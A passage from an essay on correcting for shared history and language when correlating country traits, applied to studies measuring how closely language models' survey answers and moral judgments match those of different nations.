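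Corrections for location and language also don't rule out rival predictors. Bromham and colleagues compared parasites with other features of the same countries. The diversity of birds and mammals predicted traditionalism better than either measure of parasites did, and latitude was the better predictor of religiosity and collectivism. The link with parasites remained after the correction for relatedness, but it was no more convincing as evidence of a cause than the link with bird and mammal diversity, which few people would consider causal.

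*Neighbours and relatives* examines further published correlations between culture and environment and finds that similarity between neighbouring cultures can often explain them.

### Rules of grammar

A much larger test comes from linguistics, where researchers have collected rules such as "no language has a dual (a form for exactly two things) unless it has a plural". Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 of these rules on a worldwide database of grammar. They found support for 174 rules when they treated languages as independent, but for only 89 when their model included both geography and descent. They fitted this model on 100 different language trees, so the result does not depend on any single tree.

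They then tested whether the two features in each of the 89 rules had changed together along the branches of the tree, much as Pagel's test does. Sixty rules passed, including 24 of the 30 about hierarchies, such as the one on duals and plurals, but only 8 of the 72 that link word order to some unrelated part of grammar. The correction therefore removed mostly loosely motivated rules and left the strong regularities in place.

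Verkerk and colleagues also replaced the tree with a simple control for language family. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93, yet only 67 of the 89 supported rules were still supported. Two reasonable corrections can thus produce very similar effect sizes but different sets of significant effects, which is a good reason to report the corrected slope and its interval, not only whether the effect was significant.

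Linguists proposed many of these rules in the 1960s and 1970s from small samples of mainly Eurasian languages. The size and geographical bias of the original sample made no difference to whether a rule held up, which is reassuring for older research. A poor sample is a reason to retest a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### The gender-equality paradox

The example closest to a study of wealth and alignment is the finding, from several studies, that men and women differ more in personality, interests and field of study in countries with more gender equality. One explanation is that equality leaves people free to follow innate preferences, but the most equal countries are also Western.

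Berggren and Bergh (2025), in *Simpson's gender-equality paradox*, reanalysed several of these studies, controlling for cultural region. According to Asterisk's *The gender equality paradox that wasn't*, they used seven regions, including the Protestant West, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Within regions, the association was no longer significant in six datasets and reversed in a seventh. The title refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole group disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

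Region controls did poorly in the simulation by Claessens and colleagues. Continent fixed effects still produced 35% false positives and also reduced power, so a nonsignificant result within regions is weak evidence on its own. But the associations also became much smaller within regions, and one changed direction, which low power alone doesn't explain well.

Poor measurement offers another explanation for the original pattern. Psychologists developed many personality scales in Western countries, and the scales are often less reliable elsewhere. Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) gives the example of the statement "I tend to vote for liberal politicians", which may reveal little about personality where voting rights are limited. Random error shrinks a standardized difference between two groups:

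$$d_{\text{observed}}=d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

In an invented example, men and women differ by 0.5 standard deviations in every country. Where the scale has a reliability of 0.8, it would show a difference of 0.45, and where it has a reliability of 0.5, it would show 0.35. This gap between countries would come entirely from the questionnaire. Asterisk reports that controlling for data quality alone reduced the association between sex differences and gender equality by 80% on average. Correcting for geography and language doesn't remove this error, though it may absorb part of it if related countries have similarly unreliable data.

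The dispute continues. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* concludes that the paradox exists, since gender differences in personality, negative emotions and some cognitive functions are larger where living conditions are better. It also finds that differences in mathematics and sexual behaviour are smaller in those countries, and that economic indicators such as GDP best predict the differences. Berggren and Bergh also tested economic development. Uppsala University reports that no general association remained after they controlled for cultural region and measurement quality.

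The most useful check in one study of differences between men and women was to replace gender equality with other variables that are higher or lower in the West, including invented explanations. These variables, even colder average temperatures, predicted the differences about as well as gender equality did. A researcher who finds that alignment rises with wealth can replace wealth with average temperature and see whether the correlation is just as strong.

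## What a correction cannot tell you about causes

A correlation that survives every correction for geography and language may still be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the predictor. For instance, developers would like to know whether more training text from a country raises a model's alignment with it. But the amount of text a country has is partly inherited. Australia shares a vast stock of English writing because British settlers brought the language, and they also brought laws, churches and opinions that many Americans, including those who build language models, would find familiar. Whether to adjust for this ancestry depends on which of these things affect alignment, which researchers can't determine from the dataset alone.

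### Three diagrams for one question

A causal diagram is a set of arrows from causes to effects. Suppose ancestry affects alignment through text and also by another route, such as values that a country's people share with the developers:

```
ancestry → training text → alignment
ancestry → alignment
```

Ancestry is then a confounder, a common cause of the predictor and the outcome. Let all three variables have a standard deviation of 1, and let the (invented) effects be

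$$\text{text}=0.8\,\text{ancestry}+u,\qquad \text{alignment}=0.3\,\text{text}+0.5\,\text{ancestry}+e$$

where *u* and *e* are independent of ancestry and of each other. An ordinary regression of alignment on text gives a slope of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, more than twice the true effect. Adding ancestry to the regression brings the slope back to 0.3, so here the researcher should adjust.

Now remove the direct arrow, so that ancestry matters only because it affects how much text a country has:

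```
ancestry → training text → alignment
```

The ordinary slope is now 0.3, which is correct. Adjusting for ancestry also gives 0.3, but it removes the 64% of the variation in text that comes from ancestry. With 65 countries, this raises the standard error from 0.12 to 0.20, as if the study had only 23 countries. The 95% interval widens from (0.06, 0.54) to (−0.09, 0.69), which includes zero, so a real effect is no longer statistically significant.

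So far, "text from a country" has meant text that its people wrote. But a model can also learn about New Zealanders from English text written elsewhere. If the predictor is all the training text in a country's main language, New Zealand and the United States have the same amount, and the inheritance is itself the cause under study:

```
inherited language and its text → alignment
```

Adjusting for language now means comparing New Zealand only with countries that have exactly the same amount of text. That leaves no differences in text from which to estimate its effect, so a null result would come from the adjustment and would not show that text has no effect.

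Controlling for the wrong variable can also hide an effect of ancestry. In the example without the direct arrow, ancestry raises alignment by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, all of it through text, which is a mediator (a step between a cause and its effect). A regression that includes both ancestry and text estimates the effect of ancestry as zero, even though a country with a different ancestry would have had a different score.

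The residuals are unlikely to show which diagram is right. When the predictor follows the family tree but organisms don't inherit it, Kunin (2008) recommends starting with an ordinary regression and then testing whether the residuals follow the tree too. This is sensible advice about standard errors, but it offers little protection against confounding. In the example where the ordinary slope is 0.70 instead of 0.3, only about 6% of the residual variance follows ancestry, because the regression has already attributed most of ancestry's effect to text. A test on 65 countries would probably miss so small a share.

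Random effects don't fully solve this either, because they assume that a country's departure from the line is unrelated to its predictor. When ancestry confounds the relationship, that assumption is false, and the slope usually falls between the ordinary slope and the slope from comparing related countries. A researcher can add each language group's average text volume as another predictor, so that the slope for a country's own text volume comes from comparisons between related countries.

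### The same data under two diagrams

Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, constructed an example in which two diagrams fit the data equally well but require different analyses. The example concerns the effect of body size on the abundance of bird species. Larger size directly lowers abundance, migration raises it, and migratory species are larger.

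If large size makes a species more likely to migrate, migration is a mediator. A species that grew larger would then become slightly more abundant, because it would gain more through migration than it lost directly from its size. An ordinary regression estimates this net effect correctly. If migration instead causes large size, it is a confounder. A species that grew larger would not start migrating, and its abundance would fall. A regression that corrects for the family tree then gives the right answer, because closely related species tend to share migratory habits. The two methods give slopes with opposite signs, and no test on these data can show which is right.

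English could be either a confounder or a mediator in a study of AI values. It would be a confounder if people in countries that inherited English write more of the text that models learn from, and English also raises alignment in other ways. But if people learn English because they spend more time writing online, it would be a mediator. Uyeda and colleagues conclude that correcting for a family tree is a causal assumption and reject the common view that it is simply a more rigorous form of regression.

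### One event, many explanations

Suppose eight related countries are rich, free, online and well aligned, and the other 57 are none of these. The average alignment score is 0.20 higher in the eight, which gives one equation:

$$0.20=\beta_{\text{wealth}}+\beta_{\text{freedom}}+\beta_{\text{internet}}+\beta_{\text{everything else they share}}$$

Wealth could account for all of the 0.20, or freedom could, or neither. Adding more countries of the same two kinds would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much of it is due to each factor. Some real countries fit neither kind, and these exceptions make a comparison possible. Qatar, for example, is rich and online but not free, and Ghana is much freer than it is rich. A study that claims to separate the effects of wealth and freedom should name the countries it relies on to do so, since there may be only a handful.

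Maddison and FitzJohn (2015) showed that the usual family-tree methods for testing yes-or-no traits fail to detect when a pattern arose only once. All mammals produce milk and have a particular set of middle ear bones, and no other animals have either. Each trait appeared once, on the same branch, which is little evidence that one led to the other. Yet Pagel's test for linked changes finds a highly significant association. Maddison and FitzJohn call this Darwin's scenario, because Darwin had warned against such inferences.

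Uyeda and colleagues worked out why. Let the branch where both traits appeared have length *t*, and let all the branches of the tree together have length *T*. If each trait arises exactly once, independently and at a random point, the probability that both fall on that branch is $(t/T)^2$. If one change always brings the other with it, the probability is $t/T$. The log-likelihood of the linked model is therefore higher by

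$$\ln\frac{t/T}{(t/T)^2}=\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

A tree of 65 countries in which every fork has two branches has 128 branches. If the event happened on a branch of average length, the gain is ln 128 = 4.85, just above the 4.7 that Pagel's test requires. With 40 countries and 78 branches it would be 4.36, just below. Adding 25 countries where neither trait ever appeared would thus make a single coincidence significant. (The derivation simplifies the model that the software fits, but simulations agreed with it closely.)

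The test's result is reasonable under its assumptions, because if researchers had picked the two traits blindly, it would be remarkable for them to change together once and never change anywhere else. But researchers rarely pick traits blindly. Zoologists know which features define mammals, and researchers who study AI values know before they start that wealth, democracy and individualism distinguish the West.

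Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, offer a partial solution. They simulated 100 trees of 100 species in which a single event gave one branch two new traits. The linked model received an average of 93% of the statistical support, and the independent model never won. They then added a few species with only one of the traits, and a rival model in which the rates of change vary across the tree for some unnamed reason. The evidence for a link fell sharply:

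| Where the exceptions were | Support for a link, relative to plain independence | Support for a link, relative to independence with varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the group | 59.5 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Inside the group | 78.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Both | 11.4 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

The unnamed reason might simply be "being a mammal" or, for countries, "being a British settler colony". Boyko and Beaulieu showed that much of the false evidence came from leaving out this alternative explanation. But they acknowledge that when all the evidence comes from one event, no model can show whether fur led to ear bones or the reverse.

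Scores such as alignment have the same problem. Suppose 65 countries give 64 independent contrasts, and wealth and alignment are unrelated in 63 of them. The other contrast is six times the typical size in both variables, because one ancestral population changed abruptly in both. The correlation is then 36/(63 + 36) = 0.36, with a p-value of 0.003. In simulations, Uyeda and colleagues found that contrasts linked two unrelated traits more often when such a jump was larger. Estimating Pagel's λ doesn't help, because the jump distorts the correlation at both λ = 0 and λ = 1.

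Uyeda and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against a model in which something unexplained happened on a particular branch. In a study of 22 lizard species, other researchers had found that the way lizards escape predators explained the make-up of their muscles. Much of the evidence came from horned lizards, which are unusual in many ways. When Uyeda and colleagues allowed for unexplained shifts, the explanation kept some support, though less than before. A researcher can do something similar by adding an indicator for English-speaking settler countries and checking how much of the slope for wealth remains. If little remains, the researcher can conclude only that those countries differ from the rest for reasons the study can't identify.

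### The charge of overcorrection

Some ecologists have argued that corrections also discard real evidence. Westoby, Leishman and Lord opened the debate in the *Journal of Ecology* in 1995. Their concern, as Uyeda and colleagues describe it, was that including the family tree favours some causal explanations over others. Related species may be alike because they still live in similar conditions, which keep favouring the same traits. A correction that attributes everything relatives share to ancestry hides the effect of those conditions.

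The same could be true of countries. Swedes, Norwegians and Danes may hold similar views about working mothers because of a common Nordic past, but public childcare in each country may also help sustain those views in every generation. If so, the similarity is partly an effect of present policy, and the persistence of both the policy and the views in all three countries is some evidence that they are linked.

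Harvey, Read and Nee (1995), in *Why ecologists need to be phylogenetically challenged*, replied that persistently similar conditions are only one of several reasons why relatives might be alike. They are correct, but that doesn't justify assuming one of the other reasons. Most biologists sided with the critics of Westoby, Leishman and Lord, but Uyeda and colleagues now think Westoby's group was right. Westoby, Yates and colleagues (2023), in *Phylogenetically conservative trait correlation*, still argue that researchers should not disregard the part of a correlation that follows the tree.

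The charge of overcorrection is stronger in AI studies than the ecological debate suggests, because text volume is measured with error. Developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how much text comes from each country. In the example where ancestry acts only through text, suppose the error variance is 0.36, as large as the part of text volume that ancestry doesn't explain. The ordinary slope shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3/1.36 = 0.22. Adjusting for ancestry makes the estimate less precise and biases it further, to 0.3 × 0.36/0.72 = 0.15, because half of the variation left in measured text volume is error.

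This objection does not make the uncorrected correlation trustworthy. The Nordic countries have kept their childcare, but also their Lutheran churches, strong unions and high taxes, any of which might explain the same views. The objection is a good reason to report slopes with and without the correction, and to state the causal assumptions under which each would be right.

The anthropologists Korotayev and de Munck (2003) go further and speak of "Galton's asset". They treat descent and diffusion as findings to study, because these reveal the networks through which customs spread. This approach is useful for alignment scores too. If a model's scores follow language much more closely than distance, that suggests where its picture of a country comes from. But a pattern of descent in the scores isn't independent evidence that wealth matters, so a researcher who reports the linguistic share of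 the variance as a main result still needs a correction for wealth.

### Stating the model before the regression

Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, propose that researchers write down a causal model first and derive the analysis from it. The model also covers measurement, including whether a question means the same thing in each society. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* draws on their framework for a short set of guidelines, which begins with defining the quantity that the study wants to know. For training text, the work might go like this:

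1. State the quantity. For example, by how much would the model's alignment with Kenya change if developers doubled the Kenyan text in its training data and left everything else alone?
2. Draw the arrows, including those from causes that nobody has measured.
3. Simulate countries from the diagram with a known effect of text, and check that the planned regression recovers it.
4. Repeat the simulation with any rival diagram that a reasonable critic might draw.

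The simulation is useful because an analysis that fails on data simulated from the researcher's own diagram cannot be trusted on real data. *Bridging theory and data* (2024) describes a similar workflow for research on cultural evolution.

The quantity is hard to state because any causal claim of this kind must meet two conditions, which Lonati, Lalive and Efferson explain in *Identifying culture as cause*. The first is consistency, which requires that different versions of a cause have the same effect. "Kenyan text" could mean newspapers, court rulings or arguments on social media, and a model might learn quite different values from each. The second is that one unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome. Training text almost inevitably violates this, since a model trained on more Kenyan text may also match Ugandans better.

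Lonati and colleagues also stress that neither large samples nor sophisticated statistics can identify a cause on their own. Even with a perfect correction for non-independence among 195 countries, a researcher would still have to choose between causal diagrams.

### Changing the text instead of the country

The better designs change something about the model while the country stays the same. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further, a researcher can add Kenyan text to one copy and the same amount of Peruvian text to another, then score both copies on both countries. The scores here are invented:

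| | Alignment with Kenya | Alignment with Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with extra Kenyan text | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Copy with extra Peruvian text | 0.61 | 0.69 |

A country's own text raises its score by 0.05 for Kenya and 0.06 for Peru. Both copies face the same Kenyans, with the same ancestors, income and government, so none of these can explain the difference. In a larger experiment the corresponding regression is

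$$y_{cm}=\alpha_c+\gamma_m+\beta x_{cm}+\varepsilon_{cm}$$

where $y_{cm}$ is the alignment of copy *m* with country *c*, and $x_{cm}$ is the amount of text from that country that the copy received. The intercept $\alpha_c$ absorbs everything constant about the country, and $\gamma_m$ absorbs whatever makes one copy better overall. The result applies to text added late in training, which may work differently from text that was there from the start.

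Researchers who can't retrain a model can vary the language of the prompt. They might ask a model to answer as a Kenyan would, once in English and once in Swahili, and compare both sets of answers with the same survey. Kenya's wealth and history can't explain why one set matches the survey better, but a poor translation could, so bilingual speakers should check the questions. The experiment shows only which language produces the closer match. To learn whether the volume of text matters, researchers would have to compare many languages, and nearly every language with a very large stock of text is European or East Asian.

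Comparing regions within a country holds national laws, and usually the survey organisation, constant. Indian states differ in language, income and internet use, so they could show whether a model matches people better where more text exists. But most people in the north speak Indo-Aryan languages and most in the south speak Dravidian ones. If text volume follows that divide, the states again provide only one independent comparison. The regression would also still have to correct for distance between states.

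Clustering still limits what experiments with training text can show. Random assignment can show that extra text raised alignment with the countries tested, but whether it would do so elsewhere depends on how much the effect varies between countries, and related countries probably respond alike. If text from one country also raises alignment with related countries, the researcher should assign whole clusters to receive extra text or not, as medical researchers do in trials that randomise hospitals. There are 924 ways to choose 6 of 12 countries, but only 20 ways to choose 3 of 6 clusters, so a randomisation test on six clusters can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/20, however large the effect.

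## What this means for published studies of AI and world values

Readers of a published study of AI values rarely have the data to rerun its analysis with a language matrix, but they can calculate how much dependence among the cultures would make the result non-significant.

The calculation needs only the correlation *r* and the number of countries *n*. With an effective sample size of $n_{\text{eff}}$, the test statistic is

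$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{eff}}-2}{1-r^2}}$$

To find the largest design effect (the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance) at which a result stays significant, a reader can lower $n_{\text{eff}}$ until *t* drops below the 5% threshold, then divide *n* by the last $n_{\text{eff}}$ that kept the result significant. For a regression coefficient, the reader can instead divide the reported *t* by the threshold and square the ratio.

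This is only a sensitivity check. It doesn't change the estimate, so it can't detect whether shared history has biased a slope, and it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. For comparison, in the earlier example of 60 countries in ten clusters, the design effect was 2.8 when each variable had a within-cluster correlation of 0.6, and 4.2 when each had a correlation of 0.8.

### Distance from the United States

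In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, asking each question 1,000 times. They then correlated GPT's answers with the average answers from each of 65 nations across 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of eight nations that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The model is now several generations old, so these results are dated, but later studies have copied the design.

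The main test used the 49 nations with a published score for cultural distance from the United States. Similarity to GPT fell as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. A correlation of that size is significant with nine independent countries but not with eight. To remove the significance, dependence would therefore have to reduce the effective sample size from 49 to eight or fewer, which takes a design effect of about 6. If the countries formed eight equal clusters, countries in the same cluster would have to correlate at more than 0.9 on both variables. That is hard to believe, so the result is probably still significant after allowing for dependence.

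The size of the correlation is much less certain. If the 49 countries are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.82, ignoring the minus sign. If they are equivalent to only 15 independent countries, it runs from 0.29 to 0.89, so the correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

Unlike most researchers in this field, Atari and colleagues checked for dependence. They fitted a multilevel model with random intercepts to allow for geography and found a slope of −0.90 with a standard error of 0.16. The slope is 5.6 standard errors from zero, compared with about 6.7 for the plain correlation, so allowing for geography weakened the result only a little. But they don't state in the main text which groups of countries had their own intercepts. If the groups were regions, the model didn't account for ties between countries in different regions, such as Britain and Australia.

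There is a more basic difficulty, which no correction for dependence would fix. Both variables come from the same survey. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) computed the distances between countries from earlier waves of the WVS, and GPT's similarity to a country is based on that country's answers in the latest wave. To see why this matters, let *g*, *u* and *c* be the standardized average answers of GPT, the Americans and some other country. GPT's answers can always be split into a part that follows the American ones and a remainder *e* that is uncorrelated with them:

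$$g=a\,u+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;e$$

Here *a* is the correlation between GPT's answers and the Americans'. GPT's similarity to the other country is then

$$\mathrm{corr}(g,c)=a\,\mathrm{corr}(u,c)+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\mathrm{corr}(e,c)$$

The first term is the country's similarity to the United States times a constant, *a*, and cultural distance measures much the same thing with the sign reversed. Suppose *a* is 0.8, and the American answers correlate at 0.95 with Canada's and 0.50 with Egypt's (all invented figures). The first term is then 0.76 for Canada and 0.40 for Egypt. GPT could match Egypt as well as Canada only if the part of its answers that is uncorrelated with the American answers had a correlation 0.6 higher with Egypt's answers than with Canada's.

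If a model answers much as Americans do, its similarity to other countries will almost inevitably correlate negatively with their distance from the United States. The correlation across 49 countries therefore adds little to the finding that GPT's answers resembled American ones, which Atari and colleagues had already shown directly by listing its nearest neighbours. It would be more informative alongside the same correlation for distance from the Netherlands, Uruguay, and every other country. If distance from the Netherlands predicted GPT's similarity just as well, the evidence would point to a broad group of countries rather than the United States in particular.

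GPT's answers were unusual. They happened to be closest to the West's, but they were not especially close even to those. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main statistical components, GPT fell outside the human range on two of the first twenty.

### Wealth, Westernness and internet freedom

Three further correlations in *Which Humans?* avoid the circularity because they use predictors from outside the survey. GPT's similarity to a country correlated at 0.85 with both the UN's Human Development Index and the logarithm of income per head, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. The first two correlations would still be statistically significant if only six countries were independent.

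The results for the Human Development Index, national income and internet use are not three separate findings, because the index includes national income and rich countries have more people online. The figures also do not show that income matters more than internet use. With an effective number of 15, the two intervals overlap, running from 0.60 to 0.95 for income and from 0.27 to 0.89 for internet use.

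Researchers have to put such predictors in one regression to separate them. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) did this with an older model, GPT-3.5 Instruct. The study used the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's answers to 47 WVS questions with those of 64 countries and territories, and scored each country on the five parts of WEIRD. It did not correct for ties between countries. Each part predicted the distance on its own, at least marginally, but only two were significant in the joint regression: "Rich", with a standardized coefficient of −0.47 (p = 0.004), and "Western", with −0.32 (p = 0.047). A smaller distance means better alignment, so the negative coefficients indicate that the model aligned better with richer and more Western countries.

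Almost any dependence between countries would remove the result for "Western". A design effect of 1.03 is enough. Because the label hardly varies within regions, a correlation of 0.01 in the residuals within clusters of six countries would produce that effect. The result for "Rich" disappears at a design effect of about 2.2, or 29 effective countries. In clusters of six, that takes a correlation of about 0.5 in both the residuals and the part of wealth that the other four scores don't explain. Neighbouring countries could easily be that similar in wealth and alignment, although their residuals might be less similar.

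Qi and colleagues conclude that wealth is the strongest predictor and that researchers pay too much attention to Westernness. Their figures don't establish this even if all 64 countries are independent. The coefficients are 0.47 for income and 0.32 for Westernness, each with a standard error of about 0.16, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the units. They coded Western countries as 1 and all others as −1, so the full difference between the two groups is twice the coefficient, or 0.64, which is more than the 0.47 for one standard deviation of income.

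Any evidence that wealth matters more than Westernness has to come from places that are rich but not Western, or Western but not rich. In the WVS, the rich places outside the West are mostly East Asian: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. Qi and colleagues found that a group containing the major East Asian societies and Russia was relatively well aligned. But four of the six rich East Asian places have Chinese majorities, and all six share a long history of Chinese influence, so they may count as only one or two independent cases. Anything else that East Asian societies have in common would also explain the pattern as well as wealth does.

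The same study looked for the source of the bias. Qi and colleagues used a country's number of internet users, the share of its people online, and a rating of its internet freedom as proxies for how much training text it had produced. Only internet freedom was a significant mediator, and they estimated that it accounted for about a third of the effect of Westernness and a quarter of the effect of wealth. The p-values range from 0.006 to 0.034, so design effects between about 1.2 and 2.0 would raise them above 0.05.

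The stand-ins also offer poor support for the explanation that models lean toward Western values because Westerners wrote most of the text. The number of internet users, the most direct measure of how many people could have contributed, did not correlate with alignment. Internet freedom closely follows political history, so it may just identify the same group of countries again. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the well-aligned East Asian group did not have especially free internet.

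The results of Eriksson and colleagues, which cover 90 societies and newer models, are less vulnerable to non-independence. Even their weakest correlation between development and the models' errors would remain significant if the 90 societies were equivalent to only 15 independent ones.

| Result | Countries | Fewest independent countries that keep it significant | Largest design effect it can bear |
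|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues: income, r = 0.85 | up to 65 | 6 | 10.8 |
| Atari and colleagues: internet use, r = 0.69 | up to 65 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Atari and colleagues: distance from the United States, r = −0.70 | 49 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Eriksson and colleagues: development, strongest r = −0.77 | 90 | 7 | 12.9 |
| Eriksson and colleagues: development, weakest r = −0.52 | 90 | 15 | 6.0 |
| Qi and colleagues: "Rich", controlling for the other scores | 64 | 29 | 2.2 |
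| Qi and colleagues: "Western", controlling for the other scores | 64 | 62 | 1.03 |

The robust results are all simple correlations, and they establish that models do better in a broad group of rich, connected, mostly Western countries. The results at the bottom of the table come from attempts to identify which feature of those countries is responsible, and they hold only if the countries are nearly independent of one another.

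### Telling a model which country to imitate

Developers can try to reduce a model's lean toward certain countries' values by naming a country in the prompt. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published version 2024), using five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. They used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two dimensions of values, and measured how far each model's answers were from each country's. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands and farthest from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. They then told the model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country.

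The instruction brought GPT-4o closer to 76 of the 107 countries (71.0%) and cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. For the other four models, the share of countries ranged from 72.6% to 81.3%. Tao and colleagues tested the change in distance with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which treat every country as a separate trial, and found p-values below 0.001 for all five models.

The 71% improvement rate needs no p-value if it only describes these 107 places, but a claim that the method works for cultures in general needs one. Dependence between countries weakens the evidence for that claim more than it would for a correlation, because a share is a kind of mean. If the instruction had no tendency to help or harm, 76 improvements in 107 independent trials would be 4.4 standard errors from the expected half. The result would no longer be significant with a design effect of 4.9, meaning that dependence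 multiplied the variance by 4.9. The map has eight cultural regions with about 13 countries each, so a within-region correlation of 0.32 in whether a country improved would produce a design effect that large.

Counting regions instead of countries makes the test even stricter. If most countries improved in each of the eight regions, a sign test would give p = 0.008, but if that happened in only seven, it would give p = 0.07. GPT-4o may well fall short of that majority in at least one region. The instruction did the most harm in Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan, and four of these are in western Europe. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, while Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

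The likely reason is that the default answers were already close to western Europe. GPT-4o's imitations missed by 1.57 on average, so a country that started much closer than that would usually end up farther away. Taiwan is an exception, because it started at 2.40 and still got worse. The overall share of 71% therefore depends on the mix of countries in the sample. It would probably rise with more African and Muslim-majority countries and fall with more northern European ones, even if the model stayed the same. Tao and colleagues released the distances for every country, so anyone can count the improvements by region. The regional figure is much more useful than the global one for a user in Helsinki or Amman.

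Newer models show the same pattern on a different task. *The Culture Within* tests three open-weight models, the largest of them Qwen-3.5-27B, on 9,261 everyday scenarios from 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a gift at once. When the prompt named no country, the models' free-form advice fitted local norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points, because it improved the fit far more for the other countries.

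The researchers also measured how far naming a country shifted each model's internal state. Naming the United States caused the smallest shift in all three models, and countries with larger shifts tended to gain more from being named (correlations of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.65). Removing the five English-speaking countries, which is the cluster check described earlier, lowered the correlations to 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59. Few AI studies include this check. Most of the relationship remained, so it is not just a contrast between English-speaking countries and everyone else. But the other 70 countries are also related to one another. The correlation of 0.40 would lose significance at a design effect of about 3, and the correlation of 0.59 at about 6.

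Researchers can also change the language of the prompt. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, did this with eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and three ways of prompting. Prompts in the local language improved alignment in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. As with the English and Swahili prompts for Kenya, a country's wealth and history can't explain the gain.

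The 240 cases come from only ten countries, including Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and cover eight languages: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. None of these is the language of the countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. The experiment is good evidence about those eight languages, but a forecast for Arabic or Burmese would be a guess. With GPT-5, naming the country raised China's alignment score from 0.83 to 0.90, while switching to Chinese raised it to 0.86.

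### The same lean in newer models

Liu and colleagues also ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the models matched them on 144 WVS questions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, matched the United States best (0.897), followed by Chile, Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. The bottom six, starting with the lowest, were Egypt (0.786), Myanmar, Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China.

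These lists contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Liu and colleagues compared the countries with one another and found that Egypt, Libya and Jordan have very similar opinions, so a model that matches one of them badly will also match the other two badly. Bangladesh, China and Myanmar had little in common with the other countries in the comparison. The bottom six are therefore closer to four separate failures than six. At the top, the United States, Canada and Northern Ireland belong together, but Slovakia and Mongolia don't obviously belong with them or with each other.

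Liu and colleagues explain the ranking by the abundance of English and Spanish text and by censorship in some of the countries at the bottom. Slovakia and Mongolia fit this explanation poorly because neither has much text online, and a study of wealth and alignment would not lead us to expect a high score for Mongolia. They suggest that the model learned about both countries indirectly from regional media, which is possible but untested. These two unrelated exceptions are stronger evidence than two more English-speaking countries near the top would have been.

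A country can also score high because its people give typical answers, which match almost any set of moderate answers. To check for this, Liu and colleagues also scored each country against the average human answers and compared the two scores. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did. It matched some developed countries better than the average did, but most countries worse, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, despite their high ranks.

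This baseline is sensible, but it has the same weighting problem as any mean over countries. The WVS includes 12 Spanish-speaking countries, which pull the human average towards Latin American opinion. This makes Chile look easy to match, so a model that matches it fairly well appears to fall short of the baseline.

Studies that compare the West with the rest of the world keep finding that models' moral judgments fit the West better. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tests 20 models against two surveys, covering 55 and 39 countries, and reports closer agreement with Western regions. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that recent instruction-tuned models match moral attitudes much better than older models but still do best in WEIRD nations. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) prompted one multilingual model in several languages and found that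 its moral judgments also fitted WEIRD countries best.

Gaps of this kind are valid as descriptions. A p-value for them would be as vulnerable to non-independence among cultures as a p-value for any other predictor that is constant within clusters.

### Moral stereotypes in 48 countries

Other researchers have asked models to predict people's values instead of stating their own. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*PNAS*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari had several GPT models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. They compared the estimates with ratings from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

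The three overestimated countries in that list are English-speaking settler societies with much shared history, so they count for little more than one case. The underestimated countries, Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, have less in common. They are spread over two continents and their main languages come from different families, although Islam is a major religion in all three. So the evidence that models underestimate moral concern outside the West comes from a larger number of separate traditions than the evidence that they overestimate it in the West.

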